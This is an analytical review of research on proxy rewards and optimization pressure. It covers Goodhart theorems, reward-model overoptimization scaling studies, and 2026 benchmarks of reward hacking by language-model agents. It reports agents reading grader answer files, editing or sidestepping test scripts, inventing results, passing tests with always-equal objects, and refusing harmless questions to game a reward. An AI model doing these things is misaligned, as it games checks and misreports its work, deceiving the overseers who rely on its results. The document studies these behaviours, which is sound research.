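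Mild pressure can help because, for very small *λ*, the expected true value changes by about *λ* times the covariance between proxy score and true value across the policies in *P*₀. Even a slightly useful proxy has a positive covariance, so a little pressure raises the expected true value. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and *λ* exist. The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show at what *λ* a designer with a particular proxy should stop.

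Marklund and colleagues write that *λ* "can be interpreted as optimization pressure". The expected proxy score in the formula still uses the true environment, so an agent with a low *λ* knows as much as one with a high *λ*. A low *λ* therefore doesn't limit capability, defined as success across many goals, because the same agent would be as competent as before if it were given a different goal and a high *λ*.

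They justify the title by noting that developers restrain a model by penalizing movement away from a base policy or by stopping its training early. They suggest that both can be seen as limiting how much information the agent acquires about its environment. This is partly right. The average KL divergence from *P*₀ is an upper limit on how much information the agent's *choice of policy* can carry about the environment, so an observer who saw only a low-*λ* agent's behaviour could learn little about the world from it. But the agent may have far more information than its behaviour reveals. If *P*₀ covers every policy, as it does when all blind choices are equally good, raising *λ* brings the dangerous behaviour back without giving the agent any new information.

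The argument works better for early stopping. An agent that learns about its environment only during training will know less if training ends sooner. But a language model has already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, so stopping reinforcement learning early mostly reduces optimization pressure, though the model also misses any skills the extra training would have added.

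Limiting knowledge would also prevent catastrophe in this model. As *λ* falls to zero, an agent with perfect knowledge gets exactly *V*₀. If all policies look alike to an agent with no knowledge of the environment, it also gets *V*₀ however hard it tries, because it can't tell which policy would raise its score. Catastrophe therefore requires both knowledge and pressure. Marklund and colleagues conclude that avoiding catastrophe with a fixed objective requires constraining capabilities, but Theorem 3 shows that an agent can do better than *V*₀ with its knowledge intact.

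They also note that the model differs from present practice. Developers usually stop training and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly maximizing anything, and whether it behaves as if it were is an open question.

### One wrong value at a railway junction

Cross and colleagues come closer to treating power and pressure as the same thing, because they call *k* "optimizing power" and expect it to rise as an agent becomes more powerful. They call a proxy catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every method of optimizing, expected human value falls to the lowest value any state has as *k* grows without limit.

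Their simplest world has a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a fraction *β* of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case where no state is worth exactly 1. A catastrophic proxy then passes the training test if and only if *β* is at least 1 divided by the number of states, so a single wrong value is enough. One such proxy copies the human values but changes the worst state's value to 1.

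They illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People most want both trains to go straight. They like it less if one turns unnecessarily, and least if both turn, because then the trains collide. The values below are from Cross and colleagues. The probabilities come from applying the Boltzmann rule to four states that start out equally likely.

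| State | Human value | Agent's value | Chance at *k* = 0 | Chance at *k* = 10 | Chance at *k* = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |

The expected human value falls from 0.50 with no pressure to 0.26 at *k* = 10 and 0.01 at *k* = 50. The theorem covers only the limit of unbounded *k*, where the crash is certain whatever the starting distribution. At any finite *k*, the starting distribution matters, as it did for the coding agent that could alter its scoring script. If the agent lets both trains go straight by default and crashes them only once in a million times, the chance of a crash at *k* = 10 is about 2.7 in a million, and a crash doesn't become the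 more likely outcome until *k* reaches 138.

Theorem 4.2 covers worlds in which some states are perfect. If human values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. Otherwise the agent could settle in a state that is perfect under both the proxy and human values. For example, in a world of a million states, 100,000 of them perfect, no catastrophic proxy passes a test that allows errors in up to 10% of states. A terrible outcome is still possible, because a proxy that gives the highest score to both a perfect state and a terrible one may lead the agent to the terrible one.

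These theorems hold the agent's reach fixed, but one can compare worlds of different sizes. Each extra two-way switch doubles the number of states. To exclude catastrophic proxies, the training test must allow errors in fewer than 1 in 4 states with two switches, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 with ten. If greater capability gives an agent more switches to control, a test that was strict enough may no longer be. This gives some support to the erosion argument, though it still depends on unlimited pressure.

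In a continuous world, no test of this kind can rule out a catastrophic proxy. Theorem 5.1 shows that one exists even if the designer requires the agent's values to be within any chosen tolerance of human values almost everywhere, because a spike of high value at the worst point can be made narrow enough to pass. But if the spike has a one in a billion chance under the starting distribution, the Boltzmann rule at *k* = 10 raises that to at most about 1 in 45,000. Cross and colleagues also call their construction unnatural and stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how often training would produce one.

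### Leaving something out

A proxy may fail more predictably if it ignores something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell described the world as a list of valued attributes that compete for limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum, and the proxy counts only some of them. They proved that as the proxy approaches its maximum, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the proxy further by moving resources from that attribute to one the proxy counts.

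The philosopher Sven Neth examines the result in *Against Proxy Optimization*, with an example about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

True value is the sum of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and its maximum is about 6.64, with both at about 3.32. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both start at 3, true value is initially 6. The agent can first raise it to about 6.58 by using spare resources, but true value then falls to 4.25 as the agent sacrifices beauty. If both start at 2, the same final state is an improvement, from 4 to 4.25.

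This exposes a weakness in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger claim, that optimization eventually causes arbitrarily large losses. They proved it only for cases where the minimum value of some omitted attribute is low enough. Neth points out that this minimum may be high enough to prevent any loss. The condition also excludes any true objective that has a worst possible value, although proxies plainly can fail even when the possible loss is limited.

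Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers will end up worse off than today if no quantity of papers can make up for minimal significance. The theorem concerns only where optimization ends up, so it doesn't show how soon the loss comes.

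Neth's example also shows that greater reach can help or harm, even at full pressure. "More capable" could mean having more to build with or being able to destroy more. If the resource limit rises from 20 to 200, the happiness-maximizing agent ends at 7.64, above the starting value of 6, though its shortfall from the best possible value grows from 2.40 to 5.65. If instead the limit stays at 20 and the agent gains the ability to push beauty down to −10, the final value is −5.68.

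Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and Neth's version of it both concern proxies that omit some attributes. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weighs them differently from the true objective. In their example, a restaurant agent is trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that value both are still maximized by sacrificing satisfaction completely for more meals.

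### Where the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues go further than the results so far by locating the point at which more optimization pressure starts to lower the true reward. They studied reinforcement learning in small artificial worlds, including grids, random networks of states and trees. They fixed a world and a true reward, made ten proxies at increasing distances from that reward, and varied the optimization pressure on each. Because they computed the best policies from a complete description of the world, the agent's capability was at its maximum throughout. As pressure increased, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

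The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and all the possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction inside the solid increases both. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may now lower the true reward.

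This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward points at most *θ* degrees away from the proxy, and the current path makes an angle *φ* with the proxy. In the worst case, the path is *φ* + *θ* degrees away from the true reward, and the true reward begins to fall once that sum passes 90°. This happens when cos *φ* drops below sin *θ*. The developer can observe cos *φ* because it is the rate at which the proxy is rising, as a share of its maximum rate. With *θ* at 30°, training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate, and with *θ* at 10°, at less than about 17%.

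In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. It also needs a reliable upper limit on *θ*. If the developer underestimates that angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

The faces of the solid are the limits of what is possible in that world, so greater reach would move them. If it moved them all outward in proportion, the path would keep its shape, and the rise and the fall in true reward would both grow. Karwowski and colleagues didn't vary reach. They showed that pressure can turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one while capability stays fixed, though in these worlds it usually did not.

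### Proxies that withstand full pressure

Some flawed proxies are safe to maximize completely. Suppose the expected proxy score and the expected true value differ by at most *ε* on *every* policy the agent could choose. Write *J* for true value and *Ĵ* for proxy score, and let *a* be the best policy by true value and *b* the best by proxy score. Then

*J*(*a*) ≤ *Ĵ*(*a*) + *ε* ≤ *Ĵ*(*b*) + *ε* ≤ *J*(*b*) + 2*ε*.

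The middle step holds because *b* has the highest proxy score. Full optimization therefore loses at most 2*ε* compared with the best possible policy. If *ε* is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, no matter how capable the agent is or how hard it optimizes. This is consistent with the railway example, where the proxy is right about three states out of four but its error on the fourth is as large as it can be, so *ε* is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Because the bound depends on the largest error, a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere can be much safer than one that is exactly right in almost every state but very wrong in the rest.

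Such closeness is hard to secure in practice. The argument appears in *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to write programs over several attempts. The paper replaces a computationally demanding training objective with one that takes less computation and covers a single attempt at a time. The two objectives stay close in the proof only because a KL limit keeps every policy near a reference model. Loosening that limit could increase *ε*, so the guarantee, which appears to hold at full optimization pressure, depends on limiting that pressure in advance.

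The guarantee also weakens as tasks get longer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that if we know only how large the proxy's error can be at each step, the improvement in true reward over a task of *H* steps may fall short of the improvement in proxy reward by up to 2*H* times the largest error in one step. If that error is 0.01, the possible shortfall is 0.2 over 10 steps and 20 over 1,000. An agent that can carry out longer plans could therefore do more damage with the same flawed proxy, although the total reward at stake would usually grow in proportion.

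When the errors are neither small everywhere nor huge anywhere, the effect of strong optimization pressure depends on their pattern. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), one relevant feature is how heavy the tail of the errors is compared with that of the true goal.

### What follows for capability and for pressure

Pressure can do harm by itself in the sense relevant to the erosion argument, because raising the pressure on a flawed proxy while capability stays fixed can first increase the true value and then destroy it. But no fixed amount of pressure is dangerous for every proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the extreme case of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy ranks all outcomes correctly, so no amount of optimization can make it harmful.

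Wahi also shows that distance from the base distribution is a poor guide to danger, because the load depends on whether the pressure pushes behaviour towards the proxy's errors. In the example, three outputs are equally likely under the base distribution and none has any real value, but the proxy wrongly gives one of them a point. Moving 0.280 nats away from that output produces a smaller overestimate than moving 0.013 nats towards it.

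The proofs support a narrower claim about capability. Wahi proves that if one set of policies contains another, the largest overestimate of true value in the larger set is at least as great as in the smaller one. Giving an agent more policies to choose from therefore can't reduce the margin needed to guarantee safety against *every* policy. But the agent won't necessarily find or choose the worst policy available. Wahi makes this distinction, and notes that a search through a larger set may miss an exploit that a more structured method finds quickly.

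The theorems on railways, happiness and beauty fit the same pattern. Greater reach can add states where a proxy may be wrong, or reduce the lowest level that something people value can fall to, and full pressure then makes these possibilities happen. None of these theorems shows that the load rises with capability while the pressure on a flawed proxy stays low. The erosion argument therefore needs the further premise that more capable systems will also apply more pressure, which Cross and colleagues assume but don't prove.

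## Do larger models exploit a flawed reward more when trained equally hard?

The proofs don't settle whether a more capable system also optimizes a flawed reward harder. Experimenters can test this by training models of different sizes on the same proxy and comparing how well they do on the true objective. Size is a crude measure of capability, but it is easy to set exactly. Two experiments from 2022 are still the main reference points, and they appear to disagree. One found that larger models often did more harm than smaller ones, while the other found almost no difference.

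### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine flawed versions across the four tasks. They trained each agent on a flawed reward and scored it on the true one. To vary capability, they changed the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

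| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Counts average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No |
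| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes, without a sudden shift |

The clearest failure came from a simulated highway where cars on a ramp try to merge among human-like drivers. The agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars based on the position and speed of the vehicles just ahead and behind. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy measures average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the main road a little, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

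An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. If merging holds all 20 cars to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If two cars stop on the ramp and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, because far more cars are on the main road than on the ramp. But the average commute gets longer, because the people on the ramp are stuck.

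This change came abruptly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions. They matter for safety margins because a developer who extrapolates from smaller models would get little warning.

Two of the five failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic task, the larger agent tightened restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because restricting people before hospitals visibly fill up is unpopular. In the insulin task, the larger agents lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the cost to a patient with little money. At the prices the researchers used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many people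 would want the larger agent's treatment despite the extra cost of insulin.

In Riverraid, greater ability did no harm. The player flies a plane over a river and normally scores by destroying enemies. The researchers instead rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, so they shot less but survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy reward left out most of what the game rewards, but skilled flying helped with both objectives. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

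Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations. They treat all four as forms of "optimization power", defined as the "effective search space of policies" open to an agent. This definition merges capability with pressure, because it covers both a wider choice of policies, which is greater capability, and longer training on one reward, which is mostly pressure.

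The additional tests separate the effects of model size and optimization pressure a little. With the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but the added pressure of longer training did. True reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell.

The tests of precision and observation support the opposite conclusion. When the researchers let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its proxy score stayed about the same and its true reward fell. When they increased testing in the epidemic task, which gave the agent better information about infections, its proxy score again barely changed and its true reward dropped slightly. If the proxy score measures pressure, these agents earned less true reward when they had more capability, even though the pressure was about the same. But each result comes from a single task, and the effect in the epidemic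 task was small.

### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one this model scored higher was labeled as better. They trained much smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

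One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the program kept the best of 10 answers by proxy score, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered to 0.55 when the program chose from 30,000 answers. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls.

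Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern for each method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the optimized one, and *R* the gain in gold score. For best-of-*n* sampling,

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning,

*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

A larger α means optimization brings a larger real gain per unit of distance, and a larger β means the proxy's errors reduce that gain sooner. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at α/β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and returns to zero at 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1, though it fits poorly very close to the starting point. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted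 the results with 60,000.

The quality of the proxy strongly affects these curves. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could gain more before the decline began, and training them on more comparisons helped too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data matters, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

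√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL distance allowed. Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes this limit rise slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 justifies only about 4.6 more nats. Aouad and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter policy throughout, so their law relates pressure to the quality of the proxy and leaves capability out.

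Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly equal. This gap measures how much the proxy overstates the real improvement, so the larger policy exploited the proxy's errors about as much as the smaller one did. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. They got similar results with a reward model 250 times larger.

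### Equal training and equal distance

Both results can be right because the two experiments controlled for different things. Pan and colleagues compared networks after training, regardless of how far each had moved toward the proxy. Their larger networks generally reached higher proxy scores, so size and training both increased optimization of the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved the same distance, which removes any difference in how quickly they moved.

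Suppose a small and a large model both follow the invented curve above, and the same amount of training takes the small one to *d* = 2 and the large one to *d* = 4. The small model ends with a gold score of 1.2, close to the peak, and the large one with 0.8. An experimenter who compared them after equal training would attribute the gap to size, even though the two models have the same score at any given distance.

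This explanation is incomplete, because the 6-billion-parameter policy in the 2022 experiment moved less far than the smaller one in the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Even a comparison by training steps would not have shown it closer to overoptimization. The starting points probably matter as well. The agents in the traffic simulator learned to drive from scratch, and a very small network may never learn a strategy as specific as stopping on the ramp. Both language models had already learned from a large body of text and from human demonstrations, so each could probably produce the kinds of answer that the proxy overvalued.

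KL distance is also an imperfect way to equalize optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-*n* sampling does for the same improvement. Best-of-*n* searches close to the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last.

The same doubt applies to models of different sizes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that bigger policies have more room to raise their reward while staying at a smaller KL distance. If so, matching two models by distance may let the larger one apply more pressure. This is less of a worry for the 2022 result because the gap between proxy and gold scores was closely matched across model sizes, and that measure doesn't depend on treating distance as pressure.

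The more serious limit is that the experiment tested only two policy sizes, both tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may no longer hold once models can. The gold standard was also a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any way a policy might fool the human judges it stood in for. The result is good evidence that size alone need not increase exploitation, but the models and setup ruled out the more worrying exploits.

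### Smaller models and simple features

Capability might protect against some exploits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven settings for how far the model could drift from its starting point. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

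True performance rose and then fell here too, but the smallest model fared worst. Under the same settings, it moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with one of the three methods.

Part of the difference came from length. People often prefer longer summaries, and a model can learn "longer is better" more easily than what makes a summary good. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the reward that each trained model implicitly gave it. Length predicted this reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. It was also a better predictor when training allowed less drift, whatever the model's size. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one allowed little drift, relies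 on simple features of the data.

The finding on drift complicates any plan to make a system safe by reducing optimization pressure, since a lightly trained model may rely more on a crude shortcut, even if it does less damage overall. But this experiment doesn't hold the proxy fixed, because in these methods the model is in effect its own reward model. A larger model therefore has a better proxy as well as more ability. The benefit of size may come partly from the better proxy, as it did when Gao and colleagues enlarged their reward models.

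The trend is also not always steady. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) used the same family of models with a different training objective, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the 1-billion one than like the 2.8-billion one. A comparison of only two sizes could have suggested either trend, depending on which two were chosen.

### Newer tests with more sizes

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 language-model experiment also found that size made little difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should include, and a weak language model, the verifier, decided which items an answer had met. The researchers ran the same procedure on policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Every 25 training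 steps, three much stronger models checked the rubric items for which the policy had newly won credit. If all three rejected an item, the credit counted as wrong.

About 39% of new credits were wrong at the first check, and by the end of training that share had risen by about 25 percentage points at all three model sizes. The policies also reached similar scores from the weak verifier, which suggests similar optimization pressure by that measure, although the two larger ones trained for slightly fewer steps. The strong judges rated the larger policies' answers higher, so those policies were more capable, but their share of wrong credits grew at a similar rate.

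Verifier quality mattered far more than policy size. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter policy a stronger verifier, the wrong share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and showed no upward trend. The weak verifier mostly made simple mistakes, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part requirement or accepting an answer merely for being on topic. A policy doesn't need to be very capable to benefit from such errors, which may be why size made so little difference.

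*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that size did affect when policies exploited the reward. Its experiment comes closest to varying capability and the amount of training independently. The researchers trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a 4-billion-parameter judge choosing the better of two. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard and checked progress every 10 steps for about 460 steps.

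With a judge that reasoned in writing before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion one peaked near step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Training all four equally long therefore pushed the largest well past its peak. This fits the idea that a larger model can get more optimization out of the same training, although the experiment doesn't show why its decline came sooner.

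Switching to a judge that gave its verdict immediately removed the apparent penalty for size. Larger policies earned higher gold ratings, and those with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving until after step 400.

The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold judge came from the same model family as the others and also gave immediate verdicts, so it may miss the same flaws as the judges it favoured. At its peak, one 4-billion-parameter policy began 94% of its stories with the same line. Raychev and colleagues caution that high ratings are not evidence of varied writing or of quality that people would recognize. The larger policies may have been exploiting both judges.

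Two other experiments on flawed rewards found strong effects of model size, in opposite directions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. All the models had the same reward and training budget. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

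In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing harmless questions too. A much larger model judged which responses had gamed the reward.

| Parameters | Programs that hacked the tests | Image responses that gamed the reward |
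| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 to 2 billion | 8% | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | – | 33.2% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 48% | 19.1% |
| 14 billion | 65% | – |
| 32 billion | – | 18.3% |

The programming result resembles the sudden shifts in the traffic simulator. The smallest model hardly ever cheated, while the larger ones often did. Models from three families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended with hack rates between 45% and 50%, so the result isn't limited to one family. But the experiment compares models after equal training, not at equal distance or equal proxy score, so it doesn't show whether the larger models cheated more because they understood the loopholes or because they had optimized the proxy further.

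Despite the decline in the image experiment, the judge still rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than those from the same model before reinforcement learning. The trend also depended on the training algorithm, which determines how rewards change the model. When Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else, the rate of gaming under DAPO fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. Under RLOO, it stayed at 67% to 68% at every size they tested.

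The trends plausibly run in opposite directions because the exploits differ in difficulty. Any model can refuse a question, and a weak one may have few other ways to earn as much reward. A stronger model can answer well, so it may rely less on refusing. Faking equality in a test program takes programming knowledge, which a very small model may lack. Small models' reliance on length fits this explanation, as does the flat result for the weak medical verifier, whose mistakes every policy could easily benefit from.

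If this is right, a safety measure must withstand different exploits as models grow more capable, because crude ones become less common and ones that need skill become possible. The programming and image experiments can't confirm this, because they differ in task, reward and definition of cheating. A direct test would put an easy exploit and a difficult one in the same reward, then train models of several sizes until they reached the same proxy score.

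## Is it ability or reinforcement learning that makes language-model agents game their tests?

The experiments on model size kept the training fixed while the models grew, but a company's new release usually has both more ability and more reinforcement learning than the last. If it also games its tests more often, it may have become better at spotting loopholes, or its training may have rewarded it more for using them. In 2026 several groups measured this gaming, known as reward hacking, in language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

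### Thirteen agents and their shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on the kind of work that companies give to agents. The tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and assembling a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. An agent does them either separately or in a chain, where later steps need the output of earlier ones. It has a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task. Its general instructions don't mention monitoring or cheating.

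Each run gets two separate scores. A program outside the agent's reach works out the right answer and marks the result as correct or incorrect. A second program applies fixed rules to the log of every command and file access to flag exploits, such as reading the grader's private files, editing a test script, or inventing the results of a skipped step. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, agreed with 94% of the flags, and found no exploits the rules had missed.

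In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a grader data file containing the answers, and copied them in two calls. The answers were right, so the run counts as both a success and an exploit. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a small model. It read the script that checks submissions, saw that the script never opens the trained model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty file.

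| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
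| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability predicts exploits poorly here. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard tasks Opus never used an exploit, while o3 used one in about one run in nine. Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploits on standard tasks is only about 0.26. The success rate is a slightly imperfect measure of ability because an exploit can produce a right answer. But even if all of o3's exploits produced right answers, o3 would have solved at least 76% of the tasks without one, which matches the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly ever cheated.

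The samples are small because a single run can cost as much as $50. The observed rate of zero for the two Claude models is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and the ranking of models with nearly equal rates is unreliable. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

### Two models with the same pretraining

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are a closer comparison because they have the same architecture, with 671 billion parameters, and the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. After that, V3 learned mainly by imitating good example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four task families. R1-Zero solved only 3.4 percentage points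 more tasks, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain why it used exploits 23 times as often.

Thaman cautions that this comparison of two finished models does not isolate one variable, because their whole post-training differs. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3 and also skipped the stage of imitating examples. Some of the gap may therefore come from restraint that V3 learned from those examples, rather than from R1-Zero's additional reinforcement learning.

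The other companies' models show the same pattern. Among OpenAI's models, the rate is 0.9% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and between 6.8% and 11.8% for the four reasoning models, which went through extended reinforcement learning. Google's two models show a smaller rise. These comparisons are weaker evidence because Thaman could check post-training against published documentation only for the DeepSeek pair.

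Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used exploits in 3.9% of runs, while the later, more successful Sonnet 4.5 used none. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, as part of broader training in helpfulness and safety. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore can't fully explain how often a model uses exploits, and what the training rewards and what else it includes must also matter.

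### Harder work, same loopholes

For the last column of the table, Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly, with 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and stricter checks. A typical honest solution takes 23 tool calls, up from 12. All 13 models used more exploits on the harder tasks, including the two that had used none before. The increases for those two are too small to be statistically significant individually, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

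Thaman says the available shortcuts were the same in both versions, but the harder tasks also contain more decoy files, which Thaman elsewhere counts among the things an agent can misuse. The harder version may therefore have offered slightly more opportunity to cheat as well as more work. But nobody retrained the models between the two versions, so the exploit rate rose without any change in their ability or training.

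The Boltzmann rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that without pressure, half of an agent's attempts at a task succeed honestly, 1% succeed through an exploit, and the rest fail. Success of either kind scores 1 and failure scores 0. As pressure grows without limit, the failures disappear and exploits make up 1 outcome in 51, or 2%. Suppose instead that the task is harder and only 5% of attempts succeed honestly without pressure. Exploits are still 1% of those attempts, but their share rises to 1 outcome in 6, or 17%, as pressure grows without limit.

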